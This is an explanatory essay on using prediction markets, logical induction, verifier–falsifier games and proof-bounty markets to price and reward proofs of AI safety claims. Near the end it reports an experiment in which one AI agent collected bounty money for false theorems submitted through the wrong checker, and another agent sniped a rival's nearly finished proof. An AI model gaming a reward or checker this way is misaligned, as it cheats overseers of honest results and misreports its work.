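Manifold's *Does P = NP?* is the closest thing to a contract that stays open until a proof appears. It concerns whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. It resolves once a widely accepted proof exists in either direction, and its closing date is the year 3000. In April 2025 it had 107 traders and a price of 6%.

Both sides of the market on whether P equals NP are waiting for a proof. NO holders are paid if somebody proves that P does not equal NP, so they do not depend on interest for a return. The 6% price is roughly the traders' estimate of the chance that a proof, if one comes, will show that P equals NP. It contains almost no information about whether a proof will come. A market on an AI system could take the same form, with traders betting on whether the first accepted result will be a proof of safety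 or a counterexample, but its price would no longer estimate whether either will appear.

Such a market also has to deal with false proofs for as long as it runs. One commenter linked to a paper claiming a result even stronger than "P does not equal NP" and asked whether it was valid, admitting they weren't qualified to judge. A trader on the NO side, who would have profited if the result were valid, replied "almost definitely not".

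Manifold's market *How many years after 2000 will P vs PSPACE be resolved?* has no deadline. P vs PSPACE is the problem of whether computers can quickly solve everything they can solve with a modest amount of memory. A proof in 2050 would resolve the market to 50, and if the problem is still unsolved in 2125, "the market will remain open".

Manifold's *Is the Riemann hypothesis true, false or unprovable in ZFC?* was to resolve to the answer "if found one day", and the answer was found in November 2026. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, so on a literal reading somebody still has to confirm that the Lean proof makes no essential use of the extra strength. A creator writing criteria for a proof that may be decades away cannot know what form it will take.

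The nearest example on AI safety itself is Manifold's *What will be true about safe AI?* It resolves when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, agrees that "provably safe AI" exists. By October 2025 it had three traders, who put 78% on people being able to understand such an AI's internal mechanisms and 52% on its not being based on machine learning. The market has no question on whether anyone will ever build one. Its description mentions all alignment researchers agreeing, but the resolution depends on Yudkowsky alone. The listed closing date is 2050, and there is no instruction for what to do if he dies before the market resolves.

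Other markets resolve only after a different question does. Peter McCluskey announced three markets on advanced AI in *AI markets on Manifold*, a March 2025 post on his blog, Bayesian Investor. Two concern corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down. The third, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, resolves one year after a Metaculus question on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's. McCluskey will cancel the market if no AI has met the Metaculus criteria by 2050. In October 2025 it had ten traders and stood at 35%.

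McCluskey's market resolves based on agreement on a plan rather than a proof. He intends to ask three leading AI models whether at least 90% of the main AI developers back the same clear plan for keeping further development safe, and then to check the models' answers against what human experts are saying. The plan has to be about as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the moon landing. He has promised not to trade in the market.

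Two similar markets have no cancellation rule in their stated criteria. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* depends on how the same Metaculus question resolves and has a closing date of 3000. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI?* stays open until most respondents to a yearly poll say that AGI existed in the previous year. In April 2026, the first had seven traders and the second had six. Their prices therefore reflect the opinions of a handful of enthusiasts and cannot show whether a larger market of this kind would work.

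McCluskey's cancellation date is a compromise between setting a deadline and leaving the contract open. The trigger can come at any time, but traders know that they will have an answer or their stakes back by about 2051. If AGI doesn't arrive by 2050, nobody wins or loses, so the 35% is the chance of a consensus given that it does.

The rule suits this market because either side can still win after AGI arrives. It would ruin a market on whether someone will verify a particular system. YES would win if a proof appeared by 2050, NO would win only if a counterexample appeared, and otherwise everyone would get their money back. Anyone confident that the system had the property being verified would therefore refuse to buy NO at any price, however unlikely she thought a proof was.

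## Pricing statements that may never be decided

An open-ended contract on verification is a bet on whether anyone will prove the system safe, not on whether it is safe. Some theorists have asked whether a market could sensibly price the claim that the system is safe, before anyone has a proof and even if no proof exists.

The best-known way to price statements that may never be decided is logical induction, a mathematical construction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market in which the traders are computer programs and the prices serve as probabilities for every statement in a formal language. No real money changes hands. The market models how somebody could hold reasonable opinions about mathematics while waiting for proofs.

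Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow anyone to be unsure of a provable statement. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. That fact then follows from "1 + 1 = 2", because a provable statement follows from any statement. The rules of probability require a conclusion to be at least as probable as whatever implies it, so anyone who obeys them must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't done the calculation would more sensibly give the 7 a probability of 10%. She already has all the information she needs and lacks only the time to work out the answer.

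### Traders that are programs

The market runs for an endless sequence of numbered days. Every day, a program called the deductive process releases a finite list of everything it has proved so far. On day n, for example, it might release every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem eventually appears, but one whose shortest proof is a billion characters long doesn't appear until day one billion.

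The market lists a price between $0 and $1 for every statement, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true. A trader is a program that reads all the prices through today's and places orders to buy or sell. It has to be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The size of a trader's orders must also change smoothly as prices change. Consider the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the statement is true and everyone should buy, but at 50 cents it is false and everyone should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance the market. With smooth orders a balancing price exists, and over time the price of such statements tends to 50 cents.

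Many statements never appear on the list, so the market needs another way to value a trader's shares. Garrabrant and colleagues use "worlds", each of which labels every statement true or false in a way that respects the words "and", "or" and "not". The worlds that remain possible on day n are those in which every statement released so far is true. A trader's holdings have a value in each of these worlds.

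Suppose a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. At first, in some worlds both statements are false and she has lost her $5. Then the deductive process releases "A or B". In every remaining world at least one statement is true, so her shares are worth at least $10, even if the axioms can prove neither A nor B.

A trader exploits the market if the net value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds not yet ruled out on those days, is bounded below but not above. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, the proof appears on day 10, and a trader buys one share a day. Its largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10, its shares are worth $1 each in every remaining world, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

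The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A market that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm that produces the prices. The algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, adding one more each day. It holds each trader to a budget by shrinking any order that could push the trader's losses past that budget in some world. There is no way to know what budget a trader needs, so the algorithm runs a copy of the trader for every whole-dollar budget. It then adds up all the orders, giving less weight to traders further down the list and to copies with larger budgets, and searches for prices at which the combined order gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Because the orders are smooth, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

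The combined order can therefore never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If any single trader could gain without limit, the combined order could too, because budgets cap the other traders' losses. So no efficient trader can exploit these prices.

### What the criterion guarantees

The proofs of most of the guarantees show that if prices lacked the guaranteed property, an efficient trader could profit from that forever.

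The price of every statement eventually settles down. If one kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and make 20 cents on every swing. The prices that the market settles on also obey the rules of probability. Provable statements end at $1 and refutable ones at zero, and if A implies B, B costs at least as much as A. (The inconsistent prices on Manifold's ladder of deadlines are the kind of mistake that a logical inductor eventually stops making.)

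A logical inductor can price provable statements close to $1 before their proofs appear, whereas a market that priced everything at zero until a proof appeared would get them right only afterwards. Suppose the statements "this system does not do X on test 1", "this system does not do X on test 2" and so on are all true, but the tests take longer and longer to run. Running test n proves the nth statement, perhaps only after a million days. Even so, the price of the nth statement on day n tends to $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these shares below, say, 95 cents and profit when the results came in.

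Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had good reason to believe the next one before checking it. If a sequence of statements has no pattern that an efficient trader can find, the prices instead match the overall frequency of true statements. For large n, "The nth digit of π is a 7" costs about 10 cents if the digits really are hard to predict.

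*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies the logical induction criterion to programs that never stop. If the axioms are too weak to prove that such a program never stops, the price of "this program stops eventually" stays above zero for ever. But for any sequence of such programs that is easy to write down, and any time limits that a computer can work out, the price of "the nth program stops within its limit" tends to zero as n grows. A logical inductor could likewise price "this system does X within a trillion steps" near zero while keeping the price of "this system does X some day" noticeably higher.

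### A statement and its negation

Suppose the axioms can neither prove nor refute some statement A. In a market where shares pay only on proof, shares of A and "not A" never pay, so without interest both are worthless. Their zero prices would suggest that A and "not A" are both certainly false.

A logical inductor avoids this because of how it values shares. Every world makes exactly one of the two statements true, so a pair of shares, one in each statement, is always worth exactly $1. If the pair cost 90 cents, a trader could make ten cents on each pair without knowing what A is about. The two prices therefore tend to add up to $1, although they may not on a particular day. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh identify this as the feature that distinguishes logical induction from a market in provability.

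When A is undecidable in this way, its price settles strictly between zero and $1. To show that the price can't sink to zero, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who starts with $1 and buys one share of A when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price sank to zero, the trader would end up with unlimited shares for that dollar. There is always a world in which A is true, and in that world the value of the shares would have no limit.

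The same guarantee prevents a logical inductor from becoming certain of some true safety claims. The agent described earlier does X only if it finds a contradiction in set theory, so it never does X if set theory is consistent. But the axioms of set theory cannot then prove that it never does X, so a logical inductor that relies on them would never bring the price of "this agent never does X" to $1. For each step of the agent's search, the price of "this agent does not do X at this step" would still tend to $1. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both have probabilities that are consistent in the limit and become certain of every true general claim after seeing all of its instances.

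### Claims that neither a proof of one case nor a counterexample can settle

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction takes its axioms for granted. The market pays out on a statement when the chosen theory proves it, so prices can't show whether that theory deserves trust. They would like people to base their trust in a formal theory on whether it makes money on the market.

The objection that logical induction ignores how a general claim relates to its instances is only partly right. "Input 17 makes the system do X" implies "some input makes the system do X", so in the limit the general claim costs at least as much as the instance. But logical induction gives no guarantee in the other direction. The price of the general claim can stay well above zero even though, for every finite list of inputs, the price of "an input on this list makes the system do X" converges to zero.

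One proposal sorts claims by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in them, a classification logicians call the arithmetical hierarchy. Claims that a fixed amount of calculation or waiting will settle are at the bottom. Verifiable and falsifiable claims come next, at the first level, and more complicated claims are above them.

| Level | Form | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
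| Bottom (Δ₀) | settled at a fixed time | "It will rain in London on May 1, 2030" |
| Σ₁ (verifiable) | there is … | "Bob will die" |
| Π₁ (falsifiable) | for every … | "All swans are white" |
| Σ₂ | there is … such that for every … | "There is an immortal man" |
| Π₂ | for every … there is … | "All men are mortal" |
| Π₃ | for every … there is … such that for every … | "This series of measurements converges to 2" |

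The statement "on every task, this agent eventually stops" cannot be proved or refuted just by watching the agent run. An agent that has stopped on a million tasks might run forever on the next, and one that has worked on a single task for a month might stop in the next minute. "All men are mortal" has the same form, since it means that for every man there is a day on which he dies. No number of deaths establishes this if new people keep being born, and a man who is still alive at 130 does not refute it, because he may die tomorrow.

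A question can belong to these upper levels only if it involves something unlimited, such as an agent that can keep adding memory or every future version of a system. Precise questions about a fixed model with finitely many possible inputs and outputs belong at the bottom of the table.

### Why no ordinary share will do

A platform might try to handle the upper levels by revaluing a share every day according to the evidence so far. For example, the claim "one day it will rain in London for the last time" means that there is a day such that every later day is dry. If the platform checks only the days up to today, the claim always comes out true, because even if it rained today, today is the last rainy day so far. The share would therefore be worth $1 every day, even if London keeps having rainy days forever.

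Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no other computable rule works either. Such a rule would have to give each claim a daily value that tends to $1 if the claim is true and to zero if it is false. They show that no computable rule does this for every claim in a class that includes the whole fourth level. The same is true of rules that score forecasts instead of valuing shares.

The proof relies on the fact that "the value tends to $1" is a third-level claim. It means that for every margin of error, there is a day after which the value always stays within that margin of $1. A successful rule would therefore turn every fourth-level claim into an equivalent third-level claim, which is impossible because every level contains claims that have no equivalent at a lower level.

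A small change to the argument shows that computable rules first fail at the second level. Under a successful rule, a claim would be true exactly when there is a day after which its value always stays above 50 cents, and also exactly when, for every day, there is a later one on which its value is above 50 cents. Every claim the rule could handle would therefore have both a "there is … for every" form and a "for every … there is" form, but many second-level claims have only one. So no computable rule can correctly value every claim of the type "on every input, this program eventually stops".

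### The verifier and the falsifier

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore redefine a share to give the buyer the right to play a game instead of a payment linked to the truth. They adapt the game from the logician Jaakko Hintikka.

The holder of a share plays the Verifier, and the trader on the other side plays the Falsifier. If the claim begins with "there is", the Verifier names a finite list of candidates, and the claim becomes "at least one of these works". If it begins with "for every", the Falsifier names a finite list of cases, and the claim becomes "all of these work". They continue until they reach a claim that somebody can check directly. The Verifier gets $1 if that claim is true, and otherwise the Falsifier does.

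Suppose Ann pays 80 cents for a share in the statement "this agent eventually stops on every task" and Ben pays 20 cents for the other side.

1. The claim begins with "for every", so Ben moves. He names tasks 17 and 4,000, and the claim shrinks to "the agent eventually stops on task 17 and on task 4,000".
2. Now Ann has to say how long the agent takes. She runs it on both tasks, sees it stop after 9,000 steps on one and two million on the other, and names those numbers.
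3. The remaining claim is "the agent stops within 9,000 steps on task 17 and within two million on task 4,000". A referee runs the agent for that long, finds that it does, and pays Ann the dollar.

Nobody has proved anything about all tasks. If the agent runs forever on task 4,000, every number Ann could name is wrong, and Ben wins. But if it runs forever only on some task that Ben hasn't found, Ann wins her dollar even though the claim is false. The price at which people will play therefore depends on whether bad cases exist and how good the players are at finding them.

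In the theoretical version, every efficient program eventually joins the market as a trader and player, so one of them finds the bad case. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call a claim constructively true if some program playing the Verifier can beat every program playing the Falsifier. Their main theorem is that the price of every such claim tends to $1. If a program can always win as the Falsifier, the price tends to $0.

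A claim can be true without being constructively true. For example, a series of measurements might converge to 2 so erratically that no program could find, for every margin of error, a point after which the measurements stay within that margin of 2. The Verifier then has no reliable way to play, although a right answer exists for every margin. The prices of such claims still settle, but the theorem does not determine at what values.

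The proof of the theorem also has a gap. It relies on a trader who keeps buying shares in a constructively true claim below $1 and keeps winning the game. But the rules let a player pass indefinitely, to give it time to compute a move, and some programs in the market always pass. Someone who holds shares in "no input ever makes this system do X" has no move to make and can only wait for the Falsifier to name an input. A Falsifier who knows of no bad input does best by passing forever. The holder is then right but never gets paid, like the NO holders in an open-ended contract without interest.

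No change to the proof could save the full theorem. The Verifier can win any true second-level claim, either by naming the right candidate or by searching, as Ann did, until the answer appears. If the theorem held, computable prices would therefore separate all true second-level claims from all false ones, but the argument about the two forms shows that no computable prices can do this. A time limit on moves would get holders paid, but Ann would lose whenever the agent needed longer to finish a task than she had to reply.

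### Running such a market with real money

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are not for practical use. Most of the guarantees hold only in the limit. If every price were set to zero on day 23, the market would still be a logical inductor, because mistakes on a finite number of days don't violate the logical induction criterion. A real market runs for a finite time, so the criterion can't be used to judge whether its prices are any good.

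No program can calculate, for every provable statement, the day after which its price stays within any given distance of $1. The prices of unprovable statements settle below $1, so such a program could be used to determine which statements are provable, and that is impossible for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic. The algorithm also can't be focused on a question that somebody cares about, such as whether one particular model leaks a password, because it spreads its computation over all statements and all traders.

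The treatment of money is just as unrealistic. A trader who collects unlimited shares of an undecidable statement for a dollar counts as infinitely rich because there is always a world in which the shares pay, even though nobody will ever pay her. The market also has no interest rate, so a trader has no reason to prefer a dollar today to one in a thousand years. An exchange whose customers want to spend their winnings would lack the pressure that keeps the price of an undecidable statement away from zero in this market.

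Real platforms could borrow one idea from logical inductors, which value a trader's holdings as a whole, by what they must be worth in every case that is still possible. A platform could use the same calculation to release collateral early. A trader who spots the inconsistent prices on the ladder of deadlines can buy YES for 2033 and NO for 2032, which together are sure to pay at least $1, but she may have to wait until early 2032 for that dollar. A platform that backs each pair of YES and NO shares with $1 holds $2 behind these two positions. It could give her $1 at once, together with a new share that pays another $1 if the proof arrives during 2032. The remaining dollar covers that new share and the traders on the other side in every case. She would then have a good reason to correct the prices immediately.

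The results on sequences also suggest listing many similar questions instead of one. A logical inductor prices the nth test well because bets on earlier tests have paid out. Traders could likewise learn from the outcomes of fifty attempts to verify small components, but they have no such record when they bet on one unique model. This is an analogy with a theorem about infinitely many questions, so we can't infer from it whether fifty are enough.

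The game is closer to something an exchange could run. It needs no formal theory, and it lets people bet on second-level claims that an ordinary share can't handle. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest an ordinary auction in which buyers and sellers post offers continuously. But the last step may still take too long. If Ann names a trillion years of running time, her claim is a bottom-level one that will be settled at a fixed date, but neither player will live to see it. A real platform would have to cap the numbers players may name, which changes the claim to "on every task, this agent stops within the cap", a falsifiable claim that an ordinary share can handle.

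Moves also cost money, and Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that the cost may be higher for one side. Suppose that finding a task on which the agent never stops would take a million dollars' worth of computing. If Ben holds 10,000 shares that cost him 20 cents each, he would gain only $8,000 by finding one, so he won't look. The price of Ann's side could then rise close to $1 because the search costs more than it would earn. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a separate market in which traders buy the services of players, which would show the cost of playing and let readers adjust the estimate for it. Ben would still have no reason to pay for a search.

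## Markets that pay people to find the proof

Ben had no reason to look for a task on which Ann's agent never stops, because the search would have cost him more than he could win. Traders on a contract about a proof can be in the same position, and then they only guess at the answer instead of working it out. Several designs let a sponsor who wants the proof put money into the market, with trading rules meant to direct that money to the people who find the proof.

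### The trouble with a plain bounty

The simplest way to buy a proof is to offer a bounty. The sponsor deposits money with a third party, who pays the first person to deliver a valid proof. *Mathematics as a service* (2020), a blog post about a possible website for such bounties, asks who would decide whether a proof is complete, which proof came first and who wrote it, and how provers could be sure of getting paid. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange deals with the last problem by taking the reward in advance and giving no refunds. A proof assistant can check whether a proof is complete, if the sponsor manages to state the claim formally.

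A bounty pays only the person who finishes the proof. Suppose a sponsor offers $100,000 for a proof of claim B, that a certain system never outputs a password. The system has a filter, and claim A is that the filter deletes the password from any text it receives. Alice can prove A. Bob can prove that A implies B, because he has checked that nothing leaves the system without going through the filter. If either of them publishes, the other can add the missing half and take the whole $100,000. So both may keep quiet for years, and they can't make a deal if neither knows that the other exists.

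In *Are mathematicians just not trying hard enough?*, written while the Riemann hypothesis was still open, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil doubts that even a $100 million prize would have produced a proof. DaemonicSigil argues that a million dollars was already enough to attract anyone who could solve the problem alone, but that people lacked a way to combine their efforts. The proof that Alpöge released in November 2026, found with Claude, came about without a market for combining partial proofs. Such a market is more useful when different people hold the parts.

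### Logical share splitting

DaemonicSigil's market has trading rules that copy the rules of logic:

- A share in "true", a statement that needs no proof, costs $1, and the operator always buys it back for $1. A share in "false" is free.
- Anyone can exchange a share in one statement for a share in an equivalent one, if the equivalence takes a single logical step. Longer arguments need a chain of exchanges.
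- Anyone can exchange a share in A and a share in B for a share in "A and B" and a share in "A or B", or the reverse.

The second rule pays people who find proofs. A proof of A is a chain of steps showing that A is equivalent to "true", so anyone who knows the chain can turn a share in A into a dollar. The software checks each step, so nobody has to wait for a panel to resolve the question.

The third rule is logical share splitting. It is safe for the operator because the two pairs of shares are always worth the same:

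| How many of A and B are true | Share in A + share in B | Share in "A and B" + share in "A or B" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | $0 | $0 + $0 |
| one | $1 | $0 + $1 |
| both | $2 | $1 + $1 |

DaemonicSigil credits the idea to John Wentworth, who had sketched a similar scheme in an online comment. In Wentworth's version, a contract on a true statement is worth nothing and a contract on a false one is worth $1, so his contract on A is in effect DaemonicSigil's share in "not A". Anyone can create contracts on axioms for free and convert them step by step into contracts on whatever follows. A trader who can prove a statement can therefore create any number of contracts on it for free and sell them to people who think it might be false. The operator's software receives the proof through her conversions, but the other traders don't see it. DaemonicSigil's version adds share splitting, which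 makes it easy for people who each know part of a proof to trade with one another.

Suppose shares in B, the claim that the system never outputs the password, sell for $0.60.

1. Alice takes a free share in "false". Since she can prove A, she can show that "not A" is equivalent to "false", so she converts the share into one in "not A" and sells it to Bob for $0.20.
2. Bob buys a share in B for $0.60. He has now spent $0.80.
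3. He swaps his two shares for one in "not A or B" and one in "not A and B".
4. "Not A or B" is another way of writing "A implies B". Bob can prove that, so he redeems the share for $1.

Bob's other share is worthless because A is true. He and Alice have each made $0.20, and their combined $0.40 comes from whoever sold B for $0.60.

Bob buys a share of "not A" as insurance, even though Alice knows it is worthless. He can prove that A implies B, but he doesn't know whether A is true. If A is true, his share of B pays him a dollar, and if A is false, his share of "not A" does. He would profit at any price below $0.40. He doesn't need to know whether Alice has a proof or only a hunch, and she doesn't need to know what he is trying to prove.

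The rules don't fix how Alice and Bob divide the $0.40 gain. If ten people can show that nothing bypasses the filter but only Alice can show that the filter works, the ten will bid against each other until she gets nearly all of it. If Bob could easily prove her part himself, she will get very little.

### Paying for a proof or a refutation

A sponsor who wants a proof of A can pay the operator to issue extra shares in A and then sell them at a discount. Only someone with a proof can redeem them, so the discount works as a bounty. This becomes difficult when the sponsor would be equally happy with a refutation and subsidises shares in both A and "not A".

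Suppose she sells the pair for $0.99. A trader buys a pair and applies the splitting rule, which gives him a share in "A and not A" and a share in "A or not A". The first share is worthless because "A and not A" is a contradiction. He redeems the second for $1 because "A or not A" is true by the law of excluded middle, the rule of ordinary logic that every statement is either true or false. He has made a cent without learning anything about A, and he can repeat this until the subsidy runs out.

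If the sponsor charges $1 for the pair, the free money disappears, but so does the subsidy. A prover can still profit if traders are unsure about A and price it at $0.50, but not if everyone already believes A and only the proof is missing. The second case often arises when people build a safety property into a system and then try to verify it.

*Logical Share Splitting*, DaemonicSigil's later post, therefore drops the law of excluded middle. In the resulting intuitionistic logic, a proof of "A or not A" must contain a proof of A or a proof of "not A". The pair is then worth a dollar only to someone who has proved one of them. Anyone can still turn a dollar into a pair, so the two prices never add up to more than $1, but they can add up to less. If A costs $0.70 and "not A" costs $0.05, the missing $0.25 reflects the chance that nobody ever proves or disproves A, and the cost of waiting.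 A logical inductor brings the two prices to a total of $1 even if A is undecidable.

Alice and Bob need a different trade under these rules, because "not A or B" no longer means the same as "A implies B". The later post lets a trader swap a share in one statement for a share in a stronger one. This costs the operator nothing, because the share in the stronger statement never pays unless the share in the weaker one would. If B sells for $0.80, Bob buys a share and uses his proof that A implies B to swap it for a share in A. He sells that to Alice for $0.90 and she redeems it for $1, so each of them makes $0.10.

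Dropping the law of excluded middle helps with claims such as the Riemann hypothesis, but not with the most basic kind of safety claim. Let A be "no input makes this model do X", for a fixed model with finitely many inputs. Intuitionistic logic proves "A or not A" here, because running the model on every input would settle which is true. The proof only has to show that this procedure works, so it can be short even though the procedure would outlast the universe. A trader can therefore cash in a share of A and a share of "not A" together for a dollar, as before.

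DaemonicSigil's first post suggested subsidising "A has a proof" and "not A has a proof" instead. That fails for the same reason, since a complete record of the runs would prove either A or not A. A sponsor could avoid this by limiting the length, for example to "A has a proof of at most a billion lines", because nobody knows in advance that either side has a proof that short.

### SPRIG: staking money on every step

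Share splitting requires every proof to be checkable by computer, and in 2021 few mathematicians wrote proofs that way. In *Smart Proofs via Smart Contracts*, Carré, Gabriel and colleagues (2021) proposed SPRIG, a protocol that requires full detail only where people disagree. It is designed to run on a blockchain without a referee.

A claimer publishes a proof outline as a list of formally stated steps and puts up a stake. Anyone who doubts a step can challenge it by putting up a smaller sum, called a bounty. The claimer, or anyone else, then has a limited time to answer by breaking the step into smaller ones and putting up a new stake, and skeptics can challenge those steps in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, only a proof that a computer can check counts as an answer. Whoever gives a valid answer collects the bounty. If nobody does, the outline fails and the first successful challenger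 collects from the stake.

A skeptic who sees a chance p that nobody can justify a step expects to gain p times the stake and to lose (1 − p) times the bounty. Challenging is worth it if

p > bounty / (bounty + stake).

With a $5 bounty and a $45 stake, a skeptic should challenge any step that he thinks has more than a 10% chance of failing. If the stake is only $5, that threshold rises to 50%, so readers learn much less from an outline that survives. The formula leaves out the skeptic's time, which for a long proof may cost far more than $45.

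Carré and colleagues analyse a simplified game between one claimer and one skeptic. When challenges are too expensive, every outline is accepted and half are wrong. Raising the stake attracts challenges and deters bad outlines, but it also deters people who have a correct proof and aren't quite sure of it. Carré and colleagues favour the smallest stake at which the skeptic always challenges. They consider accepting a wrong proof worse than rejecting a right one, since other people may build on the mistake, while a rejected claimer can improve her outline and try again.

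SPRIG can also start from a sponsor's question. The sponsor puts a single bounty on a statement and its negation, and the bounty goes to the first accepted proof of either. This avoids the problem of the two sides because there are no shares to cancel each other out.

Carré and colleagues also point out a weakness in an earlier proposal, Mathcoin, where people bet on unproved statements and every new statement starts at a price of 0.50. Someone can repeatedly post a trivial statement, bet on it, prove it at once and collect 1, until the fund meant to reward real work is empty. Any market that subsidises bets on statements its traders can choose has this problem.

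### Bounties on the missing pieces

*Plausibly Factoring Conjectures* argues that share splitting lets traders profit from each other's mistakes, and proposes dividing up bounties instead. In its main example, somebody has offered $99 for a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes. William Thurston can derive it from another conjecture, geometrization. He gives the platform his derivation, which stays secret, and offers $90 for a proof of geometrization. When Grigori Perelman supplies one, the platform pays him Thurston's $90, pays Thurston the $99, and then publishes both proofs. Thurston earns $9 for reducing one problem to the other.

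The derivation has to stay secret until then. Otherwise, a rival could copy it, replace one of its missing pieces with an equivalent statement, and collect the reward if somebody proved that version first.

Dividing a bounty is risky. Suppose Bob sees $10 on offer for "P and Q" and offers $3 for P and $4 for Q. If P is easy and Q is false, he pays out $3 and never collects the $10. In a safety proof, P might be a routine fact about the filter and Q the claim that nothing bypasses it. A person who can tell which parts are hard risks less, but she may then prefer to prove them herself.

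### What has actually run

DaemonicSigil had not built a share-splitting market and knew of nobody who had. The 2021 paper's case for SPRIG is theoretical, not based on a trial. The nearest thing to a test is a February 2026 experiment by Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban, reported in *Agent Hunt*. They gave four AI agents about 200 pages of a topology textbook to turn into computer-checked proofs. Another AI agent had already stated 393 theorems formally and estimated the cost of proving each one. These estimates became bounties totalling 45,000 simulated dollars, and the four agents could offer their own bounties for intermediate steps.

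In two days and 15 hours, four agents working with bounties expanded the formal text from 19,000 lines to 121,000, at a real cost of about $150. The text grew by about 39,000 lines a day, compared with about 7,000 in an earlier project in which a single agent worked on another part of the same book. Per agent, the difference is smaller, at about 10,000 lines a day against 7,000. Nobody ran four agents without bounties for comparison, so it is unclear how much the bounties contributed.

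The agents hardly used the market to buy help from each other. Of the 709 simulated dollars they put into bounties of their own, they collected 279 themselves by proving the step they had asked for, and only 114 went to another agent. Most of the rest was still on offer at the end. Unpaid cooperation seems to have mattered at least as much. Alice earned 100 simulated dollars for proving that the fundamental group, a central object in the book, is a group. Her proof used 11 small theorems that Bob had proved without any bounty.

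The experiment also produced a case of sniping. An agent could reserve a theorem for 24 hours by paying 10% of its bounty, up to a limit of ten theorems. Bob had reached the limit, so it could not reserve another theorem for which it had nearly finished a 3,716-line proof. Alice replaced Bob's work with a complete proof and took the bounty. Another agent, Charlie, used the wrong version of the proof checker, submitted false theorems and collected money for them until the researchers reset its balance.

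Errors of that kind cost more when the money is real. One reply to Ahuja (2025) recalled an early proof market that paid out a bitcoin for a "proof" of a hard theorem that exploited a bug in the proof assistant Rocq. Ahuja's post, *Agora*, had announced a play-money market in September 2025 in which people and AI agents add theorems to a shared Lean library. Another visitor replied that he could see nothing on the site, and Ahuja confirmed that there might not be much activity yet. *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, by Constantine, Pan and Ganesh, describes preliminary experiments in which groups of AI agents evolve according to their profits and losses in such a market. None of this shows that a market can get people to prove something new that they would not have proved for a plain bounty.

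### Trading first and publishing later

Someone who has finished a proof can also profit from an ordinary prediction market. If a contract on verifying a system trades at $0.40, she can buy all the YES shares on offer and then publish the proof. If she gets 10,000 shares at an average of $0.50, she makes $5,000.

Someone who proves a statement can profit by buying shares in it before publishing the proof, but the profit depends on the share price. A statement that nearly everyone accepts may trade at $0.98, which leaves the prover two cents a share, however hard the proof was. A contract on whether anyone will verify an AI system leaves a larger profit, because traders who are sure the system is safe may still doubt that anyone will prove it, and pay only five cents for YES. But traders selling YES know that the buyer may already have a finished proof. They will offer fewer shares or charge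 more for them, especially if a research group is known to be close, and that cuts the prover's profit.

A sponsor could subsidize the prover by selling 10,000 YES shares at $0.05 each, which would cost her $9,500 if a proof appears. But speculators may buy them all on the first day and resell them to the prover at $0.60, keeping more than half of the subsidy. A plain $9,500 bounty would go entirely to the prover.

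Markets can reward partial results better than a plain bounty does. Suppose Alice buys YES at $0.40 and then publishes her proof that the filter works. If the price rises to $0.55, she can sell at a profit without proving the rest. Carré and colleagues suggest running ordinary prediction markets on whether a SPRIG question will be answered in time, where someone with a promising idea who can't write it out formally could profit in the same way.

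A share-splitting market rewards traders for keeping proofs secret. If Alice has a proof of A, she can keep making free shares in "not A" and selling them until someone else can prove A. Publishing her proof would end that income. DaemonicSigil accepts that a statement's price might convince everyone it is true while only the operator has seen the proof. The operator could publish proofs after ten or twenty years, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs the proof before then. Whoever offers a bounty can make publication a condition of payment.

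A market can also reward people who find flaws. If a NO share in the market "No input ever makes this system do X" costs $0.24, someone who has found such an input can buy NO, publish the input and make $0.76 a share. Her profit comes from traders who bet on the system, so nobody has to fund a reward. But she makes the most by buying slowly before anyone else notices the flaw, and the system stays in use in the meantime. She also has a reason not to warn the developer, who might fix the system before she has bought her shares. An engineer on the project could even buy NO and leave a flaw in place. A developer who offers a bounty for flaws instead can ask for a private report and repair the system before the flaw becomes public.

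A sponsor can also offer a plain bounty for the proof and use a separate market to forecast whether anyone will claim it. The market price then depends on the size of the bounty. If a contract rises from $0.20 to $0.50 when the sponsor adds a million dollars, the increase reflects how much traders think the money will help and is not evidence that the system has become safer.

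## Paying forecasters without waiting for the answer

A sponsor who wants a forecast about a proof that may be decades away could pay forecasters this year, based on how their reports compare with those of forecasters who know more. A self-resolving market uses this comparison instead of the true answer, so nobody's money has to stay locked up until a proof appears.

### A market that stops at random

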